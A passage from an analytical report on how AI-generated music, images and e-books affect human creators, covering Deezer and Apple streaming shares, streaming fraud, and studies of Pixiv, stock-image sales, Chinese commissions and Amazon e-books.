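| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

AI uploads grew ninefold, while the number of other tracks, in the last column, shows no clear trend. If AI-generated music were already driving many musicians off Deezer, that number would probably be falling. This is a crude check, because "other tracks" include AI-assisted music and whatever the detector missed. AI uploads may also have levelled off, since Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, still put them at nearly 90,000 a day in October. Wendel also reports 42 million detections from January 2025 to August 2026,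 but the daily figures add up to only about 30 million, possibly because Deezer scanned older tracks as well.

In November 2025, fully AI-generated tracks accounted for about 0.5% of streams on Deezer. Since April 2026, the company has put their share at 1% to 3%, so it at least doubled while daily AI uploads grew by half. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams on these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the same 85% applies to the 2026 range, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

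These figures also imply that most fraud on Deezer does not involve AI tracks. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, the fake ones would be about 2.6% of all streams, less than a third of the 8% that are fraudulent.

Apple Music's figures are similar. Its head, Oliver Schusser, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but made up less than 0.5% of usage, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter* reports that Apple, in an open letter a month later, put AI music at "significantly less than 1%" of plays.

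Spotify matters more than either, with over 30% of the global streaming market according to The Ankler. Neither Spotify nor YouTube Music appears to have published AI music's share of streams. According to CMU's *Spotify is all in on AI*, Spotify's management sees the growth in AI-generated music as an opportunity, because picking the right song for each listener becomes more valuable as the catalogue grows. A Duke University project that began in January 2026 is trying to measure AI music in parts of Spotify and has promised initial findings.

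Many new Deezer customers bring playlists from other services, which gives an indirect view of those services. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In the accompanying survey by the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. So AI tracks have reached many people who do not know it, but they may still account for very little listening. For example, if each library held 1,000 tracks and 0.08% of all saved tracks were AI-generated and distributed at random, 57% of libraries would contain at least one.

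The wave of uploads came earlier in China, where AI-generated works made up 56.9% of independently released new songs in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Hangzhou government's *AI opens new horizons for China's music industry* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *If you thought the US music industry was concerned about AI* (2026) reports that Tencent Music, which runs the streaming service QQ Music, complains that rivals use AI tracks that infringe copyright "to quickly fill their music libraries". Tencent's revenue from memberships dipped slightly at the time, but this is poor evidence of displacement, because Tencent also faces strong competition from ByteDance's Soda Music, and China Daily reports that online music services in China grew by 20% in 2025.

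### How streaming fraud pays

Streaming fraud is profitable if the royalties from fake plays exceed the cost of the accounts and songs used to generate them. The main difficulty is avoiding detection, and AI-generated music makes that easier.

The best-documented case is Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who from 2017 to 2024 uploaded AI-generated songs and used automated programs to stream them (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). He had hundreds of thousands of songs and ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). In one month of 2023, the bots produced 80.9 million streams (WSOC-TV, 2026, *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*).

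If all 10,000 accounts were active that month, each played about 270 tracks a day, or more than 13 hours of three-minute songs. At an assumed 0.4 cents a stream, the month's plays would have earned about $320,000. The scheme didn't need human listeners, but it needed a large catalogue to avoid suspicion. With only 200 songs, each would have had about 400,000 plays in the month, which would look very odd for an unknown artist, while 200,000 songs would have brought that down to about 400 each. The Washington Times (2026) reports that prosecutors gave the same explanation for the size of Smith's catalogue, saying services would have noticed heavy streaming of a single song.

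ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) points out that a million songs with one stream each are economically equivalent to one song with a million streams, but payment rules can change that. Under Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold, the million songs would earn nothing. A threshold of that size would not have stopped Smith, because a song with 400 plays a month gets nearly 5,000 a year. Deezer's per-account limit would have hurt him more. A bot that plays 270 tracks a day reaches 1,000 plays in under four days, and its later plays earn much less, so he would have needed many more accounts to earn the same money.

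Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. On October 6 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), which calls the case the department's first criminal charge for AI-assisted streaming fraud. Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, but that the music industry welcomed the sentence as a deterrent.

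The case is clear evidence that AI tracks can take royalties from musicians without drawing away any of their listeners. It is weaker evidence about the recent surge in uploads, because Smith started years before cheap song generators became common. McEvoy notes that fake plays also distort recommendation software and the listening data that artists use to plan tours.

Mass uploading can also pay without bots. When another song costs almost nothing to make, even a tiny chance of a hit can justify uploading it. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cottage industry" that produces mediocre content in bulk to make money, often by passing it off as human work or faking its audience. Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop*, a blog summary of academic research, reports that AI accounts released twice as many tracks on average as human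 artists and spread them over several genres, a strategy the researchers call "spray and pray".

Deezer's data do not establish its further claim that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI tracks. The 85% figure is a share of streams, and most of the AI tracks Deezer receives are never streamed. A few fraudsters using bots could generate nearly all the fake streams even if most uploaders were hobbyists or people hoping for a hit.

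### AI tracks' share of a royalty pool

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that several artists' rights groups claimed in a February 2026 open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists". How much AI content takes from those pools depends mainly on whether the streaming service removes fraudulent streams before it divides the money.

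Suppose a service has 1,000 million streams and a pro-rata royalty pool of €4 million, so each stream earns 0.4 cents. AI tracks get 2% of the streams, or 20 million. If the service filters nothing, they receive

20 / 1,000 × €4,000,000 = €80,000

Now suppose that 85% of the AI streams are fraudulent and the service removes them first. That leaves 3 million AI streams out of 983 million, so AI tracks receive

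3 / 983 × €4,000,000 ≈ €12,200

Human musicians lose 2% of the pool without the filter and 0.3% with it.

The result is sensitive to the fraud rate. In November 2025 Deezer estimated the rate at up to 70%, and it later gave a figure of up to 85% for the whole year. The table shows AI tracks' income from the same pool under each estimate.

| AI share of all streams | Nothing removed | 70% of AI streams removed | 85% of AI streams removed |
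|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €40,000 | €12,100 | €6,100 |
| 2% | €80,000 | €24,300 | €12,200 |
| 3% | €120,000 | €36,800 | €18,500 |

If 70% of plays of AI tracks are fake, the tracks keep about twice as much money as they would if 85% were. Both of Deezer's estimates are upper limits on the fake share, so the true amount may be higher. Some of the plays Deezer counts as real may also be fakes it failed to catch, which earn money without an audience. Deezer says the effect on human artists' royalties is "minimal" on its service. The arithmetic supports that for musicians as a whole, although Deezer's payment rules are more complicated than a simple pro-rata split.

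Worldwide streaming revenue from recorded music passed $20 billion in 2024, according to McEvoy, so a 2% share would be worth about $400 million a year and a 0.3% share about $60 million. Morgan Hayduk of Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that the losses are "a billion dollars minimum". Hayduk values each percentage point of the market at a couple of hundred million dollars, so a billion is about five points. That is more than AI tracks' share of streams on Deezer or Apple Music. Given Deezer's 8% fraud rate, a billion dollars is plausible for all kinds of streaming fraud combined, but only if other services have similar rates and fail to filter out most of the fraud.

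Apple reports much less fraud than Deezer. It excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025 and says manipulation is below 0.5% of activity, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. This percentage covers fake plays of all music, so it is separate from AI music's share of usage, which Apple also puts below 0.5%. Apple fines those responsible for manipulated streams, and Schusser credits the penalty with a 60% fall in fraud over time. Apple Music has no free tier, which presumably makes each bot account more expensive to run.

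### Low demand or low exposure

Deezer attributes the low share of AI listening partly to its own policy. In its July 2026 release, the company says AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams because it keeps them out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, "drastically limiting their organic reach". It also excludes them from its charts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

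Apple Music is a better test of demand because it has been more permissive. When Schusser gave his figures in April 2026, Apple was collecting information about AI use from labels and distributors but did not show it to listeners. Apple has since announced a "Made With AI" label for later in the year. Schmahl (2026), in *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs With "Made With AI" Tag*, notes that the label does not automatically remove a track from the catalogue or from recommendations. So listeners seem to have played very little AI music even though Apple had no general rule against recommending it and did not warn them about it.

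If people listening to AI tracks account for 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams, that share is in the same range as Apple's "below 0.5%". Because the two services have different recommendation policies, their similar shares of apparently genuine listening are some evidence that demand is low and that Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations explains only part of its figure. The evidence is not strong, because Apple has not said how it calculates usage or whether its figure includes fake plays. Apple also removes an AI song if most of its streams come from manipulation, and it relies heavily on human editors, who may not choose AI tracks.

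Comparing uploads with streams also exaggerates how badly AI tracks do. Uploads are all new, but streams cover the whole catalogue, including the Beatles and last year's hits. A new track by an unknown human musician usually does badly against that competition too. Suppose tracks uploaded since January 2025 get a fifth of all streams and AI tracks get 2%. AI tracks would then have 10% of the streams on recent music, or about 1.5% after removing 85% of the AI streams as fraud. A fair comparison would match AI tracks with human-made tracks of the same age from artists with no following, but neither Deezer nor Apple has published one.

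According to Rareform Audio's summary, human-made music had higher listener engagement than AI-generated music, although many human releases also had few streams. Listeners who found a successful human artist tended to explore more of the catalogue. If that is typical, people can play an AI track without becoming fans, which matters less to a seller of background music than to a songwriter who wants an audience.

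### AI acts with real audiences

A few AI acts have found a large audience. The Velvet Sundown, a band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025, had over 850,000 monthly listeners before its self-described creator revealed in July that it was wholly AI-generated, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025). Most human bands never come near that number, though monthly listeners are a generous measure, since someone who heard one song on a playlist counts as much as someone who played the album every day.

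Two openly AI-made acts, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, have reached the Billboard charts. Monet is the avatar of Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who writes the words and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs, so the songs are AI-assisted rather than fully AI-generated. Jones signed a record deal worth several million dollars with Hallwood Media, and she might never have had a singing career without the software. Her songs may have taken another singer's place on the charts, but her success is also the kind of market entry that the expansion view predicts.

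Novelty may explain some of these successes. A Chinese programmer named Yang topped the pop charts with a song made with AI, according to City News Service's *The programmer who topped the pop charts with AI*. Yang said afterwards that "it's not that the song was that good" and that people were curious about how it was made. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points from the year before. If curiosity is the main attraction, AI acts may lose listeners as such acts become more common. Curiosity about AI would not explain The Velvet Sundown's early audience, most of whom had no reason to think the music was AI-generated.

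These acts show that people sometimes choose AI-generated music in large numbers, which refutes the strongest version of the no-audience view. AI music's share of listening could still be below 0.5%. Spotify has 777 million monthly users, so an act with 850,000 monthly listeners reaches about one user in 900. Because popularity in music is so uneven, a few hits could change that share more than the next ten million uploads.

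### Losses outside the streaming figures

Deezer's figures normally leave out AI-assisted tracks, which its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says are harder to detect. This could be a large omission, because established artists can use AI on part of a song and keep the audience they already have. In the 2026 survey, 45% of respondents found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for that artist to use AI to make a full track with little human involvement.

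AI-assisted music can also displace people who do not appear in royalty data. If a singer generates a drum part instead of hiring a drummer, the song's streams and royalties still go to a human artist, but the drummer loses a fee. Mixing engineers and backing singers can lose work in the same way.

Neither Deezer nor Apple has published AI's share of listening by genre or type of playlist, so a tiny overall share could hide a serious loss for people who make background and mood music, such as piano recordings for sleeping. Listeners in that market may not care who made a track, and many never look at the artist's name.

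Streaming data also exclude music that clients commission or license directly. A company can now generate music for an advert instead of paying a composer, and a video maker can generate a track instead of buying one from a music library. PMP Strategy forecasts that competition will be heaviest in music libraries. Composers' and libraries' losses could be large even if nobody streamed AI songs for pleasure, and streaming services could not detect or prevent them.

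### The missing causal study

No published study appears to estimate how AI-generated tracks have affected human musicians' streams or royalties. The evidence from Deezer and Apple shows how much AI music there is and how much people play it. The pool calculation converts a share of streams into an amount of money, but it doesn't show which musicians lost listeners or what those listeners would otherwise have played.

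The closest available evidence is a Gallup analysis of earnings in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. It used US Bureau of Labor Statistics data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations with high and low exposure to AI, according to Winsome Marketing's *Generative AI Hasn't Hurt Artists' Earnings — Yet*. Music directors and composers had a high exposure score of 0.7. The estimated effect on earnings was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

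This counts against the idea that AI had caused a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024. It has little bearing on streaming, because the data end just before Deezer's series begins, and AI uploads have grown ninefold since. Wages are also a poor measure for musicians who live on royalties and one-off commissions. The exposure index rates how far AI could do or assist with the tasks in a job, not how much competition comes from AI-generated works, so the same score could apply to a composer who works faster with AI and one who has lost clients to it.

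Researchers have come closer to measuring displacement in illustration than in music. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used differences in exposure to AI images among artists on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, to study how the images affected human uploads. A similar study of music could compare human artists in genres with many AI tracks, such as ambient piano, with those in genres with few, before and after song generators became popular. It would need data on each artist's streams and royalties over several years, with bot plays removed, and the streaming services hold most of that data.

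## Images: measured losses on Pixiv and on a stock-image marketplace

Posts on the art-sharing site Pixiv and on a large stock-image marketplace carry labels for AI use. AI pictures arrived suddenly in some categories on these sites but hardly at all in others. Human artists fared worse on both sites, although total sales on the marketplace grew.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Viewing is free, and artists earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers, taking commissions or selling printed books. On October 3, 2022, the writing service NovelAI launched an image generator for this style of art, priced from $10 a month. In November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with only 4% of new comics. The generator gave slightly different results each time,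 which doesn't matter for a single picture but makes it hard to keep a character's appearance consistent across the panels of a comic.

Kim and colleagues used this gap to make a difference-in-differences estimate. They sorted everyone who had posted before the launch into 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists, and compared the two groups' monthly uploads from April 2021 to March 2023. Their model controls for each artist's usual rate of posting and for the changing popularity of franchises such as Pokémon. Before the launch, the two groups' uploads followed similar trends. Afterwards, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they would have had they followed the comic artists' trend, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 15%. Excluding AI-generated posts, the fall was 11.3%.

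Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of all AI-generated content, while fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched mainly to AI. Newcomers who used AI uploaded 15 illustrations a month on average, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had been posting about 12 or more works a month, cut their uploads the most, by about 15%. The less active half posted 7% more, possibly because AI helped them with sketches and details. Earlier studies of image sites found declines of 21% to 38%, but they covered popular or curated artists, so the effect on other artists may be smaller.

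Kim and colleagues also report that uploads fell more among commercial illustrators, who mostly linked their posts to sites where they sold work, than among other illustrators (14.3% compared with 9.4%). This difference is less certain than it looks, because the 14.3% is measured relative to commercial comic artists. After the launch, those artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists, perhaps to advertise books as conventions returned after the pandemic. Relative to non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4%.

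### Lost attention and competition within franchises

Pixiv users can bookmark posts to save them. Bookmarks are dated, so Kim and colleagues could count how many new ones a post attracted each month. After the launch, illustrations by established artists received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks than expected from the trend in comics. The "about 30%" loss on Pixiv therefore refers to attention, and the loss of output was about a third as large.

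To find out whether AI pictures caused these losses, the researchers compared franchises. For each one, they divided the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted per month after the launch by the number of all illustrations posted per month before it. A franchise that used to get 1,000 illustrations a month and then got 500 AI ones from newcomers would score 0.5. Scores ranged from almost zero for some older series to nearly 0.6 for the video game Genshin Impact. They then estimated the gap between illustrators and comic artists separately for each franchise, a triple-difference design.

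Illustrators' bookmarks and uploads fell more in franchises where AI pictures were more common. According to the fitted line, a franchise with a score of 0.5 lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per post than one with a score of zero, and about 7% more of its uploads. The result for bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for uploads is weaker (p = 0.075), so the evidence that AI competition reduced the attention illustrators received is stronger than the evidence that it made them post less.

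People on Pixiv look at AI pictures. AI illustrations by established artists received an average of 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, not far below the 75 for other illustrations. On Deezer, AI tracks get very little listening, so the view that AI work has no audience seems to fit some markets much better than others.

The illustrators who faced the most AI competition also changed what they posted. Before the launch, the 15% of illustrators whose subjects were most exposed used the tags most popular with AI users, such as descriptions of a character's appearance, about 20% of the time. That share fell by about 2 percentage points, while other illustrators used such tags slightly more. Illustrators whose franchises had attracted the most AI pictures spread their work over more franchises, raising their average from little more than one a month by 0.06. Kim and colleagues interpret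 this as hedging, because AI users are less likely to flood every franchise at once. But they chose the exposed group by its past tags, and people with unusual habits in one period tend to be more typical in the next, so some of the fall in tag use might have happened anyway. Illustrators can also easily change their tags without changing what they draw, and the study had no access to the pictures.

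### Whether comic artists are a clean control

Comic artists also had some exposure to AI. Illustrations had made up over 40% of posts for about a fifth of them, and if AI discouraged them too, the true effect on illustrators is larger than 10.1%. The attention estimate, however, could be too large. Fans who tired of sorting through AI illustrations may have turned to comics, which would widen the gap between the two without any extra loss for illustrators. Illustrations and comics had also diverged in the two months before the launch, which the researchers attribute partly to an unusually big comics fair that August.

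The estimate for uploads also leaves out most of the effect of artists quitting, because the data include each artist only from their first post to their last. Someone who quit for good in November 2022 drops out of the data instead of being counted as posting nothing in later months. The 10.1% figure therefore mainly measures how much less often people posted while still active. If more illustrators than comic artists quit, the study understates crowding out.

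Kim and colleagues could not see whether illustrators posted their work elsewhere. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, checked this for DeviantArt, an art site that launched its own generator in November 2022 and at first included members' work in the training data by default. Digital artists who did not use AI posted 21% fewer works there, compared with people who make handmade crafts. But among 1,467 artists who also used Instagram, the digital artists had not cut back their posting on that site. They seem to have withheld work from DeviantArt without making less of it.

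Some Pixiv artists may also have left in protest. But NovelAI was an outside company, so leaving Pixiv would have been a less obvious protest than leaving DeviantArt, and a general protest would not explain why losses were larger in franchises with more AI pictures. Still, a site's attitude to AI can change how much people post. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, 2026) reports that activity fell on one Chinese art site after it launched a generator and rose on another after it banned AI art. The Pixiv result is good evidence of displacement from Pixiv but weaker evidence that illustrators drew fewer pictures.

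### A marketplace that admitted AI images in some categories

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license for adverts and articles. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) study one of the largest stock-image marketplaces, which they do not name. Buyers pay a subscription for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and its creator gets 33% of the net price.

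In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. It still banned AI images from "editorial" content, which includes pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market and compared 1,445 ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as "Starbucks". Their data cover about 3.3 million images.

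*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the abstract of a talk on the same marketplace, gives newer estimates. The table shows both sets; the 2025 figures are for the period after the marketplace began allowing AI images.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| All active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
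| Non-AI sellers | −22% | −29% |
| Non-AI sales | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction gives lower figures for growth, 78% for images and 39% for sales, because it reports logarithmic coefficients without converting them to percentages. The coefficient for images is 0.786, which converts to 119% (e^0.786 − 1), the figure used later in the paper. "Sellers" are people who upload to a given market in a given month, so the decline in non-AI sellers includes some who moved to other subjects or uploaded less often.

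In both versions, human sellers lost between a quarter and a third of their sales. Because the marketplace sets one price for all images, their income from new images probably fell by a similar proportion. In the 2026 version, non-AI sales and the number of non-AI sellers fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per remaining human seller hardly changed. The remaining sellers may still have lost sales, because Goldberg and Lam think that weaker sellers left, which alone should have raised the average. In the 2025 data, the remaining human sales also became concentrated among fewer people.

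The growth in total sales is much less certain than the fall in non-AI sales. The researchers could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that every sale happened in the month of upload. When they spread sales over later months, using a pattern observed in part of the data, the estimated growth in total sales dropped from 48% to 13%, while the estimated fall in non-AI sales changed only from 32% to 34%.

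### Whether brand names are a clean control

Before the policy, 82% of new pictures of brands sold, compared with 24% of new images in ordinary markets. But branded and ordinary markets followed similar trends, which matters more for difference-in-differences than their starting levels. Some photographers may have reacted to AI by switching to pictures of brands, which would make the loss in ordinary markets look larger. Goldberg and Lam found largely consistent results when they gave more weight to branded markets whose images looked least like those in ordinary ones.

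A harder problem is that much of the decline in human work came before the marketplace opened to AI images. Non-AI uploads were 14% lower in the six months after the announcement and eventually 20% lower. Some sellers may have left because they expected the competition. Or buyers may have started making their own pictures with tools such as Midjourney, which is easier for a tennis ball than for a news photograph of a real Starbucks. The authors doubt that many did, because buyers use the marketplace partly for its reliable sourcing and copyright clearance. If they did, AI still displaced human sellers, but banning AI images from the marketplace would not have prevented it. Competition on the site more easily explains the sales figures, because non-AI sales were 13% lower during those six months and 32% lower afterwards.

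### Niche markets and pictures of people

Goldberg and Lam also split the markets by whether they had more than 374 images before the policy and, separately, by whether they mainly contained pictures of people. The table converts their 2025 coefficients to percentages.

| | Small markets | Large markets | Mostly without people | Mostly with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new images | +163% | +85% | +87% | +145% |
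| Non-AI images | −13% | −25% | −23% | −17% |
| Non-AI sellers | −18% | −25% | −24% | −20% |
| All sales | +63% | +35% | +33% | +59% |
| Non-AI sales | −23% | −38% | −31% | −32% |

On most measures, human sellers lost more in large markets than in small ones, although according to the paper's abstract "smaller niche markets are particularly at risk". The exception was the share of new non-AI images that sold, which fell by about 7 percentage points in small markets, compared with 4 in large ones. Small markets also grew more, probably because AI made it worthwhile to supply pictures that had been too expensive to stage for a handful of buyers. This growth is the study's best evidence for the expansion view.

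Pictures of people need a release, in which the person shown agrees to the use of their likeness. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule helps human photographers stand out, since AI images can resemble real people whose permission is hard to get. Fewer human sellers left these markets than other markets, but their sales fell just as much, so the rule may have kept photographers uploading without protecting their income.

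### Prices and orders for commissioned art in China

Prices were fixed on the stock marketplace, and viewing on Pixiv was free. On Mihuashi, China's leading site for commissioned art, customers state a budget and artists offer to do the work, so AI can also affect prices. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies the site after hackers leaked NovelAI's model on October 6, 2022. Anyone could then run the model for free, including people in China who had been unable to use foreign AI services.

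The researchers compared orders for *tachie*, full-body portraits of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers. They report that average prices fell by 64% while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These figures are again logarithmic coefficients. They can't be percentages, because 121% more orders at 64% lower prices would reduce revenue by about 20%. Converted to percentages, they show that prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

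Even these numbers are based on what customers posted, including many orders that nobody completed, and on the bottom of each customer's price range. For completed orders, prices fell by 39%, the number of orders roughly tripled and revenue nearly doubled. Artists who had registered before October 2022 won 97% of those orders. Zhang and colleagues conclude that established artists benefited and should embrace AI.

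That conclusion goes too far. The study does not record whether the artists used AI. If they drew everything by hand, they made three times as many pictures for twice the money, but if they used AI for much of the drawing, they may have earned far more per hour. The dominance of established accounts is also unsurprising, because the data end in February 2023 and newcomers had less than five months to win customers. A few of the artists could also have received most of the extra orders.

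The comparison has only one exposed category and one control, so anything else that changed for *tachie* in October 2022 would look like an effect of AI. The published standard errors are close to zero only because they leave out this uncertainty. Wallpapers are also a doubtful control because an image generator could supply some of them, such as the paper's own example of a background for a virtual streamer. If customers began generating wallpapers instead of ordering them, the comparison would exaggerate the growth in *tachie* orders.

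Most of the growth came from people ordering pictures for personal use. Their orders rose about nineteenfold and their prices fell by 63%, while commercial orders rose by 48% and their prices fell by 9%. Cheap portraits could plausibly have attracted new customers, but such a large increase in a few months may also reflect a change in how Mihuashi promoted or classified personal orders.

### How sales can grow while human sellers lose

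Total sales can grow even as AI images crowd out human sellers, because the total includes sales of AI images. Suppose a typical market on the stock marketplace would have had 100 sales without AI, all of human-made pictures. Applying the estimated percentages gives the results below.

| | 2025 version | 2025 version, sales spread over time | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sales | 68 | 66 | 72 |
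| AI sales | 80 | 47 | 110 |
| Total | 148 | 113 | 182 |
| Human sales lost | 32 | 34 | 28 |
| Net extra sales | 48 | 13 | 82 |

In the 2026 version, AI images sell 110 times. If each lost human sale went to an AI image, 28 of these sales, about a quarter, replaced human ones and 82 were new. With the estimate that spreads sales over time, the share that replaced human sales is nearly three-quarters. Human sellers lose about the same amount under both estimates, but the gains to buyers, AI sellers and the marketplace differ. Better evidence that the market expanded would therefore strengthen the case for admitting AI images without making human sellers any better off.

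The number of new images rose 136% while sales rose 82%, so the average new image sold about 23% less often. This dilution came in addition to displacement.

Some of the growth may have come from other companies. Goldberg and Lam observed only one marketplace, so purchases by buyers who switched from a competitor would count as new sales. According to *The Silent Collapse*, an article from CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, Getty Images' revenue from creative stock pictures fell by 4.5% in 2024. That decline is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason not to apply the 82% to the whole industry.

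It is also unclear how much buyers gained from the extra choice. The 2025 paper emphasised that AI increased variety. Goldberg's newer abstract says that AI images are "heavily concentrated" in their characteristics, which may limit their value, and that human sellers have moved into niches. This supports Benzell and Fradkin's doubt about books, that AI may add many similar works and few outstanding ones.

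### Applying the results to 2026

The data for all three studies end between February 2023 and about early 2024. NovelAI's early generator could not reliably draw the same character twice, so comics could serve as a control. By March 2025, OpenAI's image generator could redraw a user's picture in another style, such as that of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Tools that can work from an existing drawing should make it easier to keep a character consistent. A new study that compared illustrators with comic artists could find a smaller gap simply because AI was displacing both groups.

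PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports 313 million AI images and 342 million photographs on Adobe Stock. The AI images accumulated in three years, while the rest took about twenty. Human sellers may now face much stronger competition than they did in 2023. But the sellers most likely to leave may already have gone, so percentage losses need not keep rising with the number of AI images.

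More recently, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. The artists reported overwhelmingly negative effects, including fewer job opportunities. The survey has no comparison group, and most participants strongly opposed generative AI, so the results can't show how much of the lost work was due to AI. But the survey includes artists the platform studies miss, such as staff artists and freelancers whose clients hire them directly.

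*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports yearly interviews with a group of digital painters in China from 2021 to 2025. The group shrank from 17 people to 13 over that time. Many moved from resisting AI to using it reluctantly, often because their peers were using it. If artists on Mihuashi have done the same, an established artist's account is no longer good evidence that a person drew the picture.

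Some customers care a great deal about whether a person made the work. Buyers in online commission communities pay partly for an artist's labour and skill, according to *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of how these communities handle suspected AI use. Artists can support their claims of authorship with sketches, unfinished versions or a drawing demonstration. An illustrator who can prove authorship may therefore keep customers whom a stock photographer would lose, but only those who will pay extra for human work.

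## Books: more titles and a dispute over who loses

Someone who buys a novel on Amazon has little way of knowing who or what wrote it. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but does not tell buyers. Two research teams studied this market in 2026. Reimers and Waldfogel found a small gain for readers and no sign that established authors were publishing less. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that AI text was diluting the market and that novels without any were earning less. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because neither team measured what authors earn.

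### Three times as many new e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language e-books by searching Amazon for each category and month. About 100,000 came out each month from 2020 to mid-2022, compared with over 300,000 a month in late 2025. Non-fiction grew fastest. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest of 2025, new travel releases increased 9.1-fold and self-help 5.3-fold, while romance grew 3.1-fold and literature and fiction 1.3-fold. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week.

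Amazon disputes the tripling, saying its internal metrics showed less growth, but it would not share them, according to FlowingData (2026). A book listed in two categories may count twice in the search counts, but that would exaggerate the growth only if newer books appeared in more categories than older ones. Bowker, which registers identification numbers for US books, recorded 38.7% more self-published titles in 2025 than in 2024, while Reimers and Waldfogel's count rose by 67%. Bowker's figure supports a surge but can't confirm its exact size, because many self-published e-books never get an identification number.

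The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through Pangram Labs' detector to find out how many of the new books contained AI text. They classed a book as AI if the detector found any AI text, so the class includes AI-assisted books. The last two columns below show their yearly totals multiplied by the detected shares.

| | New e-books | Share with AI text | With AI text | Without AI text |
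|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | about 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

AI books account for about nine-tenths of the growth since 2022. The number of other books shows no lasting fall, which is evidence against large-scale crowding out. This evidence is not conclusive, because a book with a human-written opening and AI text further on would be counted among the other books.

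### Ratings as a measure of use

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's use by how many customers have rated it, whether the rating is high or low. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the researchers recorded each book's total on February 6 and April 5, 2026, worked out how fast totals grow at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after publication. If books typically have a quarter of their six-year total after four months, a four-month-old book with 10 ratings counts as having 40.

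The number of ratings follows sales moderately well. Among e-books released between 2017 and 2020, the correlation between log ratings and log sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. Fradkin, who works for Amazon, warned on Justified Posteriors that the share of buyers who leave a rating shifts whenever a platform changes how it asks for one. That is a serious problem for comparing books from 2021 and 2025, but less so for comparing AI and non-AI books from the same category and month. In the latter comparison, AI books drew 61% fewer ratings. They also had worse sales ranks, which do not depend on ratings.

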